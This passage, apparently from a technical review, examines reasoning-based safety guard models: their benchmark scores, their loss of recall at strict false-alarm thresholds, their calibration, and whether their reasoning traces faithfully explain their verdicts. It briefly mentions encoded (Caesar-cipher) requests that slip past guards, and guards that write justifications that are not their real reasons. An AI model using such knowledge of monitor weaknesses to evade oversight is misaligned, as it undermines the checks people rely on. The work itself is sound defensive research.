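A reasoning trace gives the model more steps to work out the answer but no new facts, because the model writes it from the same conversation and policy. Na argues that ordinary moderation rarely needs these steps. In the trained LeanGuard, ranking items by a single number calculated from the model's internal state placed a harmful item above a harmless one about 93% of the time.

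Applying a new policy can take more steps. Alibaba gives the example of a rule that covers text about medicines only if it encourages people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. The guard model has to identify the drug, decide whether it needs a prescription, check where the text tells people to buy it, and ignore what the model learned earlier about medical content. A reasoning guard can write down each result and use it in the next step.

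Alibaba's researchers also ran their tests of new e-commerce rules and of widened or narrowed categories on Qwen3. These general-purpose models have a built-in switch for reasoning, and the researchers tested them with it on and off. The next table adds these results to the YuFeng-XGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard scores from the same tests.

| Model | Reasons first | New rules: recall | New rules: F1 | Changed scope: recall | Changed scope: precision | Changed scope: F1 |
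|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | No | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On the new rules, reasoning helped Qwen3-8B find violations it otherwise missed. It raised almost no false alarms with or without reasoning. The larger Qwen3 model found many of those violations without reasoning, so it gained less.

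Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's F1 on changed scope from 0.07 to 0.71, but that gain overstates the improvement, and the model remained poor at the task. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B called almost everything safe and Qwen3-32B flagged almost every violation, but both had a precision of 0.50, which is what random flagging would give if half of the items were violations. If the test does have that balance, flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.67. Reasoning would have raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50% to about 60%, and the model would have flagged about 75% of the allowed content.

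YuFeng-XGuard, which has the same number of parameters as Qwen3-8B, came close to the reasoning models without reasoning first. For its training on edited rules, a larger model, such as Qwen3-32B, wrote the rules and then, in a separate run, judged each example and explained its judgment. Another model checked the results. In effect, the larger model did much of the reasoning in advance, and YuFeng-XGuard learned from its conclusions.

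In one published example, a rule added to YuFeng-XGuard's policy banned certain goods, including hunting tools, and a user asked for three selling points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. The model gave the new category a probability of 0.67 in a single step, before it wrote any explanation. Connecting a mousetrap to hunting wildlife takes some thought, but the model did not have to write out the connection first.

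These tests probably favor YuFeng-XGuard, because Alibaba's researchers built them and the kinds of rule changes match those in the model's training. Reasoning could help again under a policy with a different structure. In *LPG*'s test of deleted rules, for example, Qwen3-4B did better when it reasoned first, and it beat a specialized guard model either way.

Sreedhar and colleagues used two sets of custom policies to test guard models trained with and without reasoning. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, attempts to override a model's instructions, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA covers settings in which the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that allows slurs or a film script with graphic violence. The scores are F1 in percent.

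| Base model | Test | Label-only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DynaGuardrail | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CoSA | 81.8 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | DynaGuardrail | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | CoSA | 81.8 | 83.7 |

Reasoning helps most clearly on CoSA, where the policy can contradict what the model learned in training. In the game setting, it raised the Llama model's F1 from 72.0 to 86.5. DynaGuardrail overlaps more with the training categories, and reasoning made little difference there on average, though it reduced the Gemma model's F1 on tax advice from 87.4 to 74.5. Reasoning seems to help most when a guard model has to set aside a familiar rule, but the benefit varies with the base model.

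### Learning from fewer examples

Reasoning might also reduce the amount of labeled data a developer needs. Sreedhar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on random samples of WildGuard's data, using four samples of each size. The average F1 rose from 74.6 with 500 examples to 78.0 with 1,000, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000. The full dataset gave 84.1, so the remaining examples added almost nothing.

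Part of this improvement comes from longer training, not more data. Each model initially made five passes through its examples, so a smaller sample meant fewer updates. When Sreedhar and colleagues made 50 passes through 500 examples, the score rose to 82.8. Five passes through 5,000 examples, with about as many updates, scored only 1.2 points higher. A few hundred examples with good traces can therefore work almost as well as several thousand if the model sees them often enough.

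Sreedhar and colleagues say that reasoning guards need far fewer examples than label-only guards. A reasoning guard trained on 2,500 examples scored 82.8, roughly matching the 83.2 of a label-only guard trained on the full dataset. This evidence is incomplete, because they trained only reasoning guards on the smaller samples, and a label-only guard might also have done nearly as well with 2,500 examples.

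Na's results make this plausible. LeanGuard scored 81.43 when trained on a quarter of GuardReasoner's data (about 32,000 examples), about 1.5 points less than when trained on all of it. But 32,000 examples is still many more than 5,000, and LeanGuard is a different kind of model, so a direct test would need to train both types of guard on the same small samples.

GuardReasoner continued to improve with more data. After the first training stage, its 8-billion-parameter version's F1 on prompts rose from 77.83 with about 100,000 examples to 80.21 with about 117,000, then stayed nearly flat. Liu and colleagues changed the mix of datasets as they added examples, so the gain could come from greater variety. Training on 5,000 similar examples may be enough for one kind of content but not for another.

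Besides labels, a developer needs a strong model to write a reasoning trace for each example and someone to check for bad traces. Reasoning is most likely to save money when reliable human labels are expensive and generated traces are cheap.

### Using a policy instead of examples

A developer can start using gpt-oss-safeguard with a new policy without any labeled examples. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave the model policies and content to judge, and used reinforcement learning to reward judgments that matched those of human experts. This trained the model to apply policies in general, so that it can apply a new one without further training.

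OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with gpt-oss, the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from. One column shows results from a test that gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The other two columns show F1 on public test sets. All figures are percentages.

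| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

A model can score below 50% on the first test even if it is usually right about each policy. If it had a 93% chance of being right on each of ten policies, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

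All six models can reason, so these results don't measure the value of reasoning itself. They do show that training models to apply policies makes them much more accurate. This extra training raised accuracy by 11.5 points for the smaller gpt-oss model and 13.8 for the larger one. Without it, the larger model was less than half a point more accurate than the smaller one.

On the public test sets, the reasoning models are not clearly more accurate than a good guard that outputs only a label. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which writes no reasoning, scored slightly lower under its loose reading than gpt-oss-safeguard on OpenAI's moderation set and slightly higher on ToxicChat. The models used different policies, so small differences mean little. OpenAI suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. A model that reasons from the policy is much more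 useful to a developer who has a new rule and no labeled examples.

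## How reasoning affects performance when false alarms must be rare

A guard model's default verdict matches a threshold of 0.5, but a service that can accept false alarms on only 1% of safe requests needs a stricter one. At that stricter threshold, reasoning can make the model catch far fewer unsafe requests. Chegini and colleagues trained a guard model whose recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%.

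### Reading the score in both modes

The study covers two tasks. In safety detection, the model classifies prompts or responses from nine test sets. In hallucination detection, it checks whether retrieved text supports an answer to a question.

Chegini and colleagues tested general-purpose Llama and Qwen models, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and models fine-tuned for each task. The fine-tuned safety guard is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GuardReasoner's data.

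To get a score without reasoning, the researchers add the beginning of a structured answer to the prompt, stopping where the verdict belongs, and read the two-word verdict score for "Safe" and "Unsafe" there. To get a score with reasoning, they let the model finish its trace, then add the same opening and read the score. The only difference is that the model's input now includes the trace.

The researchers fine-tuned the guard on examples with reasoning traces, then ran it with reasoning on and off. The 40.0% is its score with reasoning off, and a guard trained only on labels could score higher or lower.

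### What this means for 10,000 requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The table applies the fine-tuned guard's average recall to this traffic at four false positive rates.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Harms caught without reasoning | Harms caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 1% | 99 | 40 | 14 |
| 3% | 297 | 55 | 32 |
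| 5% | 495 | 63 | 46 |

At a 1% false alarm rate, both modes produce 99 false alarms, but the guard catches 26 more harmful requests without reasoning. About 29% of its flags are correct without reasoning, compared with 12% with reasoning. The gap narrows as the allowed false alarm rate rises.

At its default threshold, the guard with reasoning catches about 77 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags about 1,515 safe ones, so only 5% of its flags are correct. Making the threshold strict enough to reduce those false alarms to 99 means missing 63 of the 77 harmful requests it had caught. A developer who saw only the default recall of 77% and accuracy of 81% might expect a slightly stricter threshold to remove most of the false alarms while missing few more harmful requests.

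Part of the accuracy gain also depends on the default threshold of 0.5. On OpenAI's moderation test set, reasoning raised the fine-tuned guard's accuracy from 67% to 81%. Yet a randomly chosen unsafe prompt outscored a randomly chosen safe one 95% of the time without reasoning and 92% of the time with it. The guard ranked the prompts better without reasoning, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for those scores. Across all nine test sets, the same measure was 88.4% without reasoning and 85.5% with it. A developer who used labeled examples to choose the threshold could probably get some of the extra accuracy without reasoning.

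### Why a stricter threshold doesn't remove the errors

With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Without reasoning, more of its scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors tended to be less confident.

To see how the scores became so extreme, Chegini and colleagues cut the trace off after each token and read the verdict score at that point. In one example from ToxicChat, the probability an untuned Llama model gave that a safe input was unsafe rose from 9% initially to 99% by the end of the trace. Average scores for false alarms rose in the same way across several models and both tasks.

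Some of that average rise comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They looked at items that ended as false alarms, so every final score had to be above 0.5, whatever the starting score. But this selection doesn't explain why the scores approached 1.

A more direct explanation is that the trace usually states the conclusion before the model gives its verdict. In the forged doctor's note example, suppose the guard model is unsure about the training purpose and, before reasoning, would give "unsafe" a probability of 0.55. If it then writes a trace that ends by calling the note fraud, that probability might rise to 0.99, because almost no other word fits after that sentence. The score now mostly measures whether the verdict agrees with the trace, and no longer reflects the model's earlier doubt.

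*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same explanation for why scores cluster at the two extremes. It found that this clustering lowered recall at 90% precision, which also depends on a strict threshold.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested the explanation on models that answer questions about images. The researchers took 3,900 reasoning traces that mentioned the model's final answer, hid every mention of it, and recalculated the answer's probability. They measured how well this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Hiding the answer in the trace raised the score to 0.475, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Confidence tended to be lower when traces were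 longer, so length alone doesn't explain the inflated scores.

Five invented requests show how accuracy can rise while recall at a strict threshold falls.

| Request | Correct verdict | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| B | Unsafe | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| C | Safe | 0.58 | 0.998 | 0.79 |
| D | Safe | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
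| E | Unsafe | 0.45 | 0.990 | 0.72 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model gets three requests right without reasoning and four with it, because the trace corrects the mistake on E. If the service can't accept any false alarms, the model without reasoning can use a threshold of 0.6 and still catch A and B. With reasoning, it needs a threshold above 0.998 to exclude C, and then it catches nothing.

A developer can handle extreme scores by setting the threshold at 0.9999, but only if unsafe responses score higher than safe ones. The fine-tuned guard often failed to rank them this way. When it reasoned on XSTest, it caught 97% of unsafe responses at the default threshold, but under 3% at a 5% false positive rate and none at 1%. More than 1% of the safe responses must have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring unsafe one. Without reasoning, the guard caught 78% of unsafe responses at a 1%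 false positive rate.

Standard recalibration can't solve the problem for the same reason. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the raw scores by a constant so that confidence better matches accuracy. For a choice between two words, this leaves every item in the same order, so recall at 1% false positives doesn't change. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, warns that recalibration can't recover information the scores no longer contain.

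Rounding can make the problem worse by giving different inputs the same score. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. A developer can avoid many of these ties by storing the difference between the two raw scores in a more precise format, but this doesn't help if the scores rank the inputs in the wrong order.

### Differences between models and tasks

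All nine models that Chegini and colleagues tested had lower average recall at 1% false positives on the safety test sets with reasoning than without it. The loss varied widely, as the table shows for seven of the models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% without reasoning | Recall at 1% with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
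| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 8B, untuned | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |

Reasoning lowered the Llama model's recall by only about 2 points before fine-tuning, but by 26 points afterwards. It also lowered recall substantially in the three models built to reason. Training a model to reason may therefore reduce recall at strict thresholds more than prompting an ordinary model to reason does.

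The accuracy gains are less consistent than the losses in recall. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the untuned Llama model and the distilled DeepSeek-R1. At the default threshold, reasoning eliminated 705 of the Llama model's 1,095 false alarms and added only 63 new ones. The model's overall accuracy still fell, so it must have missed more unsafe items.

The clearest exception is CovidQA, a hallucination test built from questions about COVID-19. QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives was 26.6% without reasoning and 70.6% with it. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at its default threshold, so it had few confident errors to exclude to reach 1%. By comparison, the fine-tuned guard's false positive rate on the safety tests was 15.3% at its default threshold. K2-Think and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 also did much better on CovidQA with reasoning, while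 Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned for hallucination detection, did worse.

Reasoning generally seems to suit hallucination detection better than safety classification, probably because the model has to compare the answer with a passage of text. Averaged over the six hallucination sets, QwQ-32B still had lower recall with reasoning (39%) than without it (52%) at 1% false positives, but the two modes were level at 3%. On the safety sets, recall with reasoning was still well behind at 5% false positives. Chegini and colleagues changed "can hurt" to "hurts" in their title for the 2026 conference version, but the CovidQA results fit the earlier wording better.

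### Confidence stated in words

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, used this method for gpt-5.4-mini because OpenAI's interface does not provide that model's token probabilities.

Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the stated confidence with the token probabilities from the same prompt. The table shows average recall at a 1% false positive rate.

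| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated in words | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated confidence, but token probabilities without reasoning were about twice as good as stated confidence with or without reasoning. The two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, with a rank correlation above 0.8 both with and without reasoning. They differed at strict thresholds because the stated numbers are coarse. Suppose the highest confidence a model states is 95, and it gives "unsafe, 95" to 3% of safe items. The developer can then choose a false positive rate of 3% or 0%, but not 1%. In three of the nine test sets, recall from the stated confidence was zero with and without reasoning.

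Stated confidence did better in some cases. On OpenAI's moderation set, stated confidence with reasoning had a recall of 29.0%, compared with 23.2% for token probabilities without reasoning. Developers without access to token probabilities may find stated confidence usable, but they need to test it on their own data.

The prompt also affected recall when QwQ-32B reasoned. Its token scores gave a recall of 8.1% with the ordinary safety prompt and 16.8% with the prompt that also asked for its confidence. Without reasoning, recall was about 31% with either prompt.

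### Recovering some of the lost recall

Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure, from 60% to 99%. With reasoning, requiring 90% certainty raised recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction had less effect without reasoning, but the models still did better overall without reasoning than with it.

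Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better because the score without reasoning separates items that reasoning pushed to the same extreme. Among the five invented requests, A and C have identical scores with reasoning, but their averages are 0.96 and 0.79 because the model scored C lower without reasoning. With the averaged scores, a threshold of 0.8 catches A and B without a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.5 still classifies four of the five requests correctly.

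On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives to 79.2%, better than either mode alone. The gains on safety tests were smaller. Averaging gave Qwen2.5 32B its best accuracy of the three options, 82.2%, but its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues don't report averaged scores for the fine-tuned safety guard, which had the most recall to regain. Averaging also requires the full reasoning trace, so it is no faster than a reasoning guard.

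The two modes don't need equal weight. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes general decision models that reason only when their first answer is uncertain, then weight the first answer at 25% and the answer after reasoning at 75%. In one example, a model has to apply a company's rules to a request to export data. It first gives the correct option, "approve", a probability of 0.408. After reasoning, it changes its answer to "approve", with a probability of 0.995. The weighted average is 0.848, which still reflects the model's initial doubt.

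Zhuang and colleagues chose this weight because it gave good probabilities on held-out examples similar to the training data. On a harder test involving computation, their 9-billion-parameter model was most accurate when it ignored the first answer. A developer of a guard model would have to choose the weight on their own labeled examples, by comparing recall at the false positive rate they intend to use.

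Another remedy is to sample several traces and average their scores. If seven of ten traces lead to a score of 0.99 and three lead to 0.01, the average is about 0.70, which shows a disagreement that a single trace would not. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* proposes this method and also prompting the model to reconsider its first decision. Sampling ten traces means generating about ten times as much text, and averaging helps only if the traces sometimes disagree.

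Welch and colleagues found that agreement between ten sampled answers was a good guide to correctness on tasks where reasoning helped. On MathVista, a set of math questions about images, the ranking score for agreement rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with it. On a test of recognizing dog and cat breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, the score fell from 0.525 to 0.264. Ordinary moderation may be more like recognizing breeds than answering math questions.

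Developers can also try to fix the problem through training. A reward based only on correct verdicts treats a wrong answer at 0.99 the same as a wrong answer at 0.60. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the truth, penalizes them by 0.98 and 0.36, so the model scores better if it stays uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. Zhuang and colleagues rewarded reasoning that improved a similar score. In their 4-billion-parameter model, this training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy after reasoning from 9.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced the gap much further, to 3.1 points without the training and 3.2 with it. The main benefit of the training was shorter reasoning traces that ended properly.

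### Later evidence and its limits

Later tests of trained guard models also show lower recall with reasoning, but they don't isolate its effect. Na reports that at a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so reasoning may account for only part of the gap. Comparing Na's matched pair of Llama models at the same rate would be a much cleaner test.

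In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a reasoning guard for text and images. The guard gave 99.8% of items a score at or very near 0 or 1, and when false positives were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. This result is not independent of the LeanGuard study, which has the same author. The reasoning guards in Na's two studies and in Chegini and colleagues' study also all learned from GuardReasoner's data or from its successor for images, so reasoning guards trained in other ways could behave differently.

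In tests outside moderation, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found less extreme scores in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 than in gpt-oss and Magistral. It suggests that traces which weigh several options preserve more uncertainty, but the models also differ in other ways that could explain the result. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, so its scores may also be extreme, and a developer should check them before setting a strict threshold.

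Other work supports the mechanism more than the exact size of the loss. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that language models used as judges often gave more concentrated scores after reasoning, and that removing the reasoning often improved their judgments. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) combined six signals to predict whether a model's answer was right. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability raised the predicted chance that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on.

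Models that answer without written reasoning can also give unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, a guard model that answers directly, had a high rate of errors made with more than 90% confidence, even though it ranked items well.

Errors in the test labels could also distort these results. Suppose 2% of the items labeled "safe" are harmful, and a perfect guard model gives every harmful item the same top score. Any threshold that flags the harmful items would also flag that 2%, exceeding the 1% limit on false alarms, so the guard's measured recall would be zero. The human review of GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes suggests that wrong labels are common enough to matter. Some of the "confident errors" in Chegini and colleagues' results may be correct verdicts. Checking the labels of the highest-scoring "safe" items in both modes would show how many.

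A developer who wants to repeat the comparison also needs many safe examples. With 500 of them, a 1% false positive rate means five false alarms, and the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. With 10,000, the margin is about 0.2 points.

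## Whether written reasoning explains the verdict

A reviewer reads a reasoning trace to learn why the guard model flagged the content, but the trace may not contain the real reason. For example, a guard model that flags anything with a letterhead and a signature might flag a forged doctor's note and write that using it would be fraud. The verdict would be right and the reasoning sensible, even though the model flagged the note for its letterhead and signature.

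An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. Explanations can have other good properties without being faithful, and each property needs its own check.

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The stated reasons produced the verdict | Change the reasons and see whether the verdict changes |
| Plausible | The reasons convince a reader | Ask readers |
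| Consistent | The verdict follows from the stated reasons | Compare the trace with the verdict |
| Useful | The explanation helps someone do a task | Measure the task with and without it |

The fraud explanation is plausible and consistent, and it may help the reviewer, but it isn't faithful. A faithful explanation would be "The reply has a letterhead and a signature." That would convince nobody, but a developer would learn more from it, because they could fix the problem by adding harmless letters with letterheads to the training data.

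### Resampling the trace

Researchers can test a trace's influence by having the guard write a new trace for the same input and give its verdict again. Random sampling makes each trace different, so a verdict that depended on the details of the trace should change fairly often. In the LeanGuard study, Na found that resampling changed a reasoning guard's majority verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the guard mostly decides on a verdict first and then writes a justification.

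A majority vote hides some of the disagreement between individual traces. If each trace had a 20% chance of leading to the less common verdict, a majority of five traces would still give the usual verdict 94% of the time. In the study of a guard for text and images, Na compared individual traces without a vote, and two traces for the same text input led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time.

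Verdicts with longer traces were also no more accurate in that study, with a correlation of −0.03 between length and correctness. This is weaker evidence, because a guard may produce longer traces for harder cases, which would hide any benefit from the extra length.

### Probing the internal states

While a language model processes a token, it represents the text up to that point as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, without changing the guard model, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the content is harmful. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

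Na trained a linear probe on a reasoning guard's internal states at the point where the guard gives its verdict, then applied the same probe to states from earlier in the reasoning trace. The probe's score for harmfulness was about 0.67 both at an early token and at the verdict. Na takes this as evidence that the guard had settled on its verdict before it wrote the trace.

A less dramatic explanation for the result is that the guard processes the whole conversation before it generates the first token of the trace, so its internal state should already contain information about harm. A probe can detect that information whether or not the guard has used it to reach a verdict.

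A score of 0.67 is also oddly low for a settled verdict. Chegini and colleagues found that a reasoning guard usually gives its chosen word a probability close to 1, so if the probe tracked the guard's commitment, its score should have approached 1 by the end. A flat average could also come from scores that rise for some inputs and fall for others, or from a probe that gives nearly every input the same score. Measuring the probe's accuracy at each point in the trace would help distinguish these possibilities.

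A model's verdict can also change completely while it writes, as in Chegini and colleagues' ToxicChat example. That example came from an untuned Llama model, so it doesn't refute Na's result for a trained guard.

### Can reasoning matter if the verdict is stable?

Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper several times, using different methods, should get 408 every time because the working is reliable. That person might still be unable to get the answer without the paper. Similarly, a guard model could reach the same verdict through many different reasoning traces and still be unable to reach it without writing one.

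Training can make verdicts more consistent across samples. GuardReasoner's second stage, for example, targets cases where the sampled answers disagree. If the training works, better reasoning traces may be part of the reason the verdicts agree more often.

Resampling also doesn't measure the quantity in Na's formal argument. Na assumes that writing a trace rarely changes the verdict the guard would give without one. Resampling compares one trace with another, so it would show no changes if every trace corrected the same initial mistake.

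Na also considers an argument from information theory. The guard writes the trace using only the conversation, so the trace can't contain any information about the correct verdict that the conversation lacks. If X is the conversation, R is the trace and Y is the correct verdict, then I(Y; R | X) = 0. Na accepts that this argument covers only information and that a trace could still make the verdict easier to compute.

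Some of the prompts in TRACE hide a request with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The coded text determines the original, so decoding it adds no information. But a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. To judge the coded text in one step, it would have to both decode the message and apply the policy within that limit. If it writes out the decoded text first, it can then judge the request like any other.

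A guard that can reason may still fail to do this. Wu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of only 15% on TRACE's encoded prompts.

The most direct test compares a classifier's verdicts with and without written reasoning. On OpenAI's moderation test set, reasoning raised the accuracy of Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned guard by 14 points, so the verdict must have changed on at least 14% of prompts. Some of those changes may have occurred because the guard was not trained to answer immediately. Even so, its reasoning did more than justify the verdicts it would have given without it.

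Reasoning can also make a guard noticeably more accurate while changing few verdicts. If a guard's first verdict was wrong on 15 of every 100 inputs and the trace corrected 5 of them, reasoning would remove a third of the errors. The resampling and probe results therefore don't show that the trace failed to improve accuracy. Na's finding that a matched label-only guard was equally accurate is better evidence that reasoning added little on those benchmarks.

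### Replacing the text

Researchers can also replace the explanatory text with irrelevant or false text. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) did this with guardrails that give an AI agent predictions about its actions. With one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the agent could behave safely without accurate predictions but needed them to complete its tasks. Irrelevant text raised its safety score by 3.5 points compared with normal predictions but lowered its task completion score by 10.5. With inverted predictions, it scored 90.1 out of 100 on safety but only 13.7 on task completion.

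A similar test for a reasoning guard would replace its trace with one written for a different message, or with an argument for the opposite verdict. If the verdict stayed the same, the content of the trace would have had little influence. A changed verdict would be harder to interpret, because a trace usually states its conclusion and the guard might only be repeating it. The researcher would have to remove the conclusion and see whether the remaining reasoning still changed the verdict.

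### Checking the trace against the policy and verdict

Consistency is easier to measure than faithfulness because it requires only the text. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, have a language model score two parts of it from 1 to 10. Policy grounding measures whether the trace applies the policy correctly to the content. Decision entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the trace. A weighted average combines them:

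consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

A decision entailment score of 10 means that the trace fully supports the verdict, and scores from 1 to 3 mean that the two seriously contradict each other. Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contradiction. In under-enforcement, the trace identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe". In over-enforcement, the trace supports allowing the content but the verdict is "unsafe".

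The average can hide a serious contradiction. With λ = 0.5, a trace that scores 10 for grounding but 3 for entailment, because it applies the policy perfectly but contradicts the verdict, gets 6.5, the same as a trace that scores 6 and 7. Developers can find such contradictions by checking the entailment score separately.

To train their guard, ConsisGuard, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write traces for known verdicts and kept those with high consistency scores. They then identified the parts of the network that most affected the trace and the verdict, and trained the guard to keep activity in those parts close to the pattern seen with consistent traces. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter ConsisGuard with its base model and with a version trained using DPO, the preference method in GuardReasoner's second stage.

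| Model | Prompts: consistency | Prompts: F1 | Responses: consistency | Responses: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.39 | 69.9 | 8.50 | 68.1 |
| DPO | 9.65 | 80.7 | 9.71 | 80.9 |
| ConsisGuard | 9.36 | 81.6 | 9.42 | 81.7 |

The DPO version had the most consistent traces but a slightly lower F1 than ConsisGuard. The gap in consistency may not mean much, however. In another of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the same base model had the same F1 on prompts but a consistency of 8.02 instead of 8.39, a larger difference than the one between DPO and ConsisGuard.

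The consistency score also helped select ConsisGuard's training traces, so a high score partly shows that the guard learned to produce reasoning that the scoring model rates highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring model may be biased and that the method needs broader human validation.

Even if the scoring were perfect, a high score wouldn't show that the reasoning is faithful. A guard that reaches a verdict first and then writes a matching justification would also get 10 for entailment. Low scores are more informative, because a trace that supports "safe" can't fully explain an "unsafe" verdict.

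### When the verdict contradicts the reasoning

People can also check for contradictions. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced ARBITER, a guard that writes the best case for calling a prompt safe and the best case for calling it unsafe, in up to 24 tokens each. It then compares the two cases in up to 40 tokens, names the winner and gives its verdict.

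Two annotators read ARBITER's traces for 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. The winner matched the verdict in 99.5% of cases, but the written comparison supported the verdict in only about 85%. The token limit may have cut off some of the other 30 or so comparisons before they favored a side.

The comparison matched the correct label in about 80% of cases. Based on ARBITER's error rates on the full test set, its verdicts would be right about 86% of the time on an equal mix of safe and unsafe prompts. The verdict therefore seems to depend on more than the comparison.

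The training data may be partly responsible. The base model wrote the traces without seeing the correct labels, and the researchers added the correct winner and verdict afterwards. When the base model's comparison favored the wrong side, ARBITER learned from the example to contradict its own reasoning. Islam and colleagues added a training objective that pulls the comparison toward the correct side, but the human check suggests this didn't eliminate the problem.

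GuardReasoner's training largely avoids such contradictions because GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote the traces, but this means the guard learns from justifications of a known answer. Neither approach directly trains the guard to write the reasons that produced its verdict.

### Deleting the evidence

When ARBITER labels a prompt unsafe, it also lists the exact words or phrases that make it unsafe. The list comes after the verdict, so it can't have influenced the verdict, but it can still identify the words that did.

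To test this, Islam and colleagues deleted the phrases from the prompt and ran ARBITER again. If the phrases mattered, the probability of "unsafe" should fall. The table shows the average probability for three versions of ARBITER, each tested on data from its own training source.

| Data source | Full prompt | First phrase deleted | First three deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
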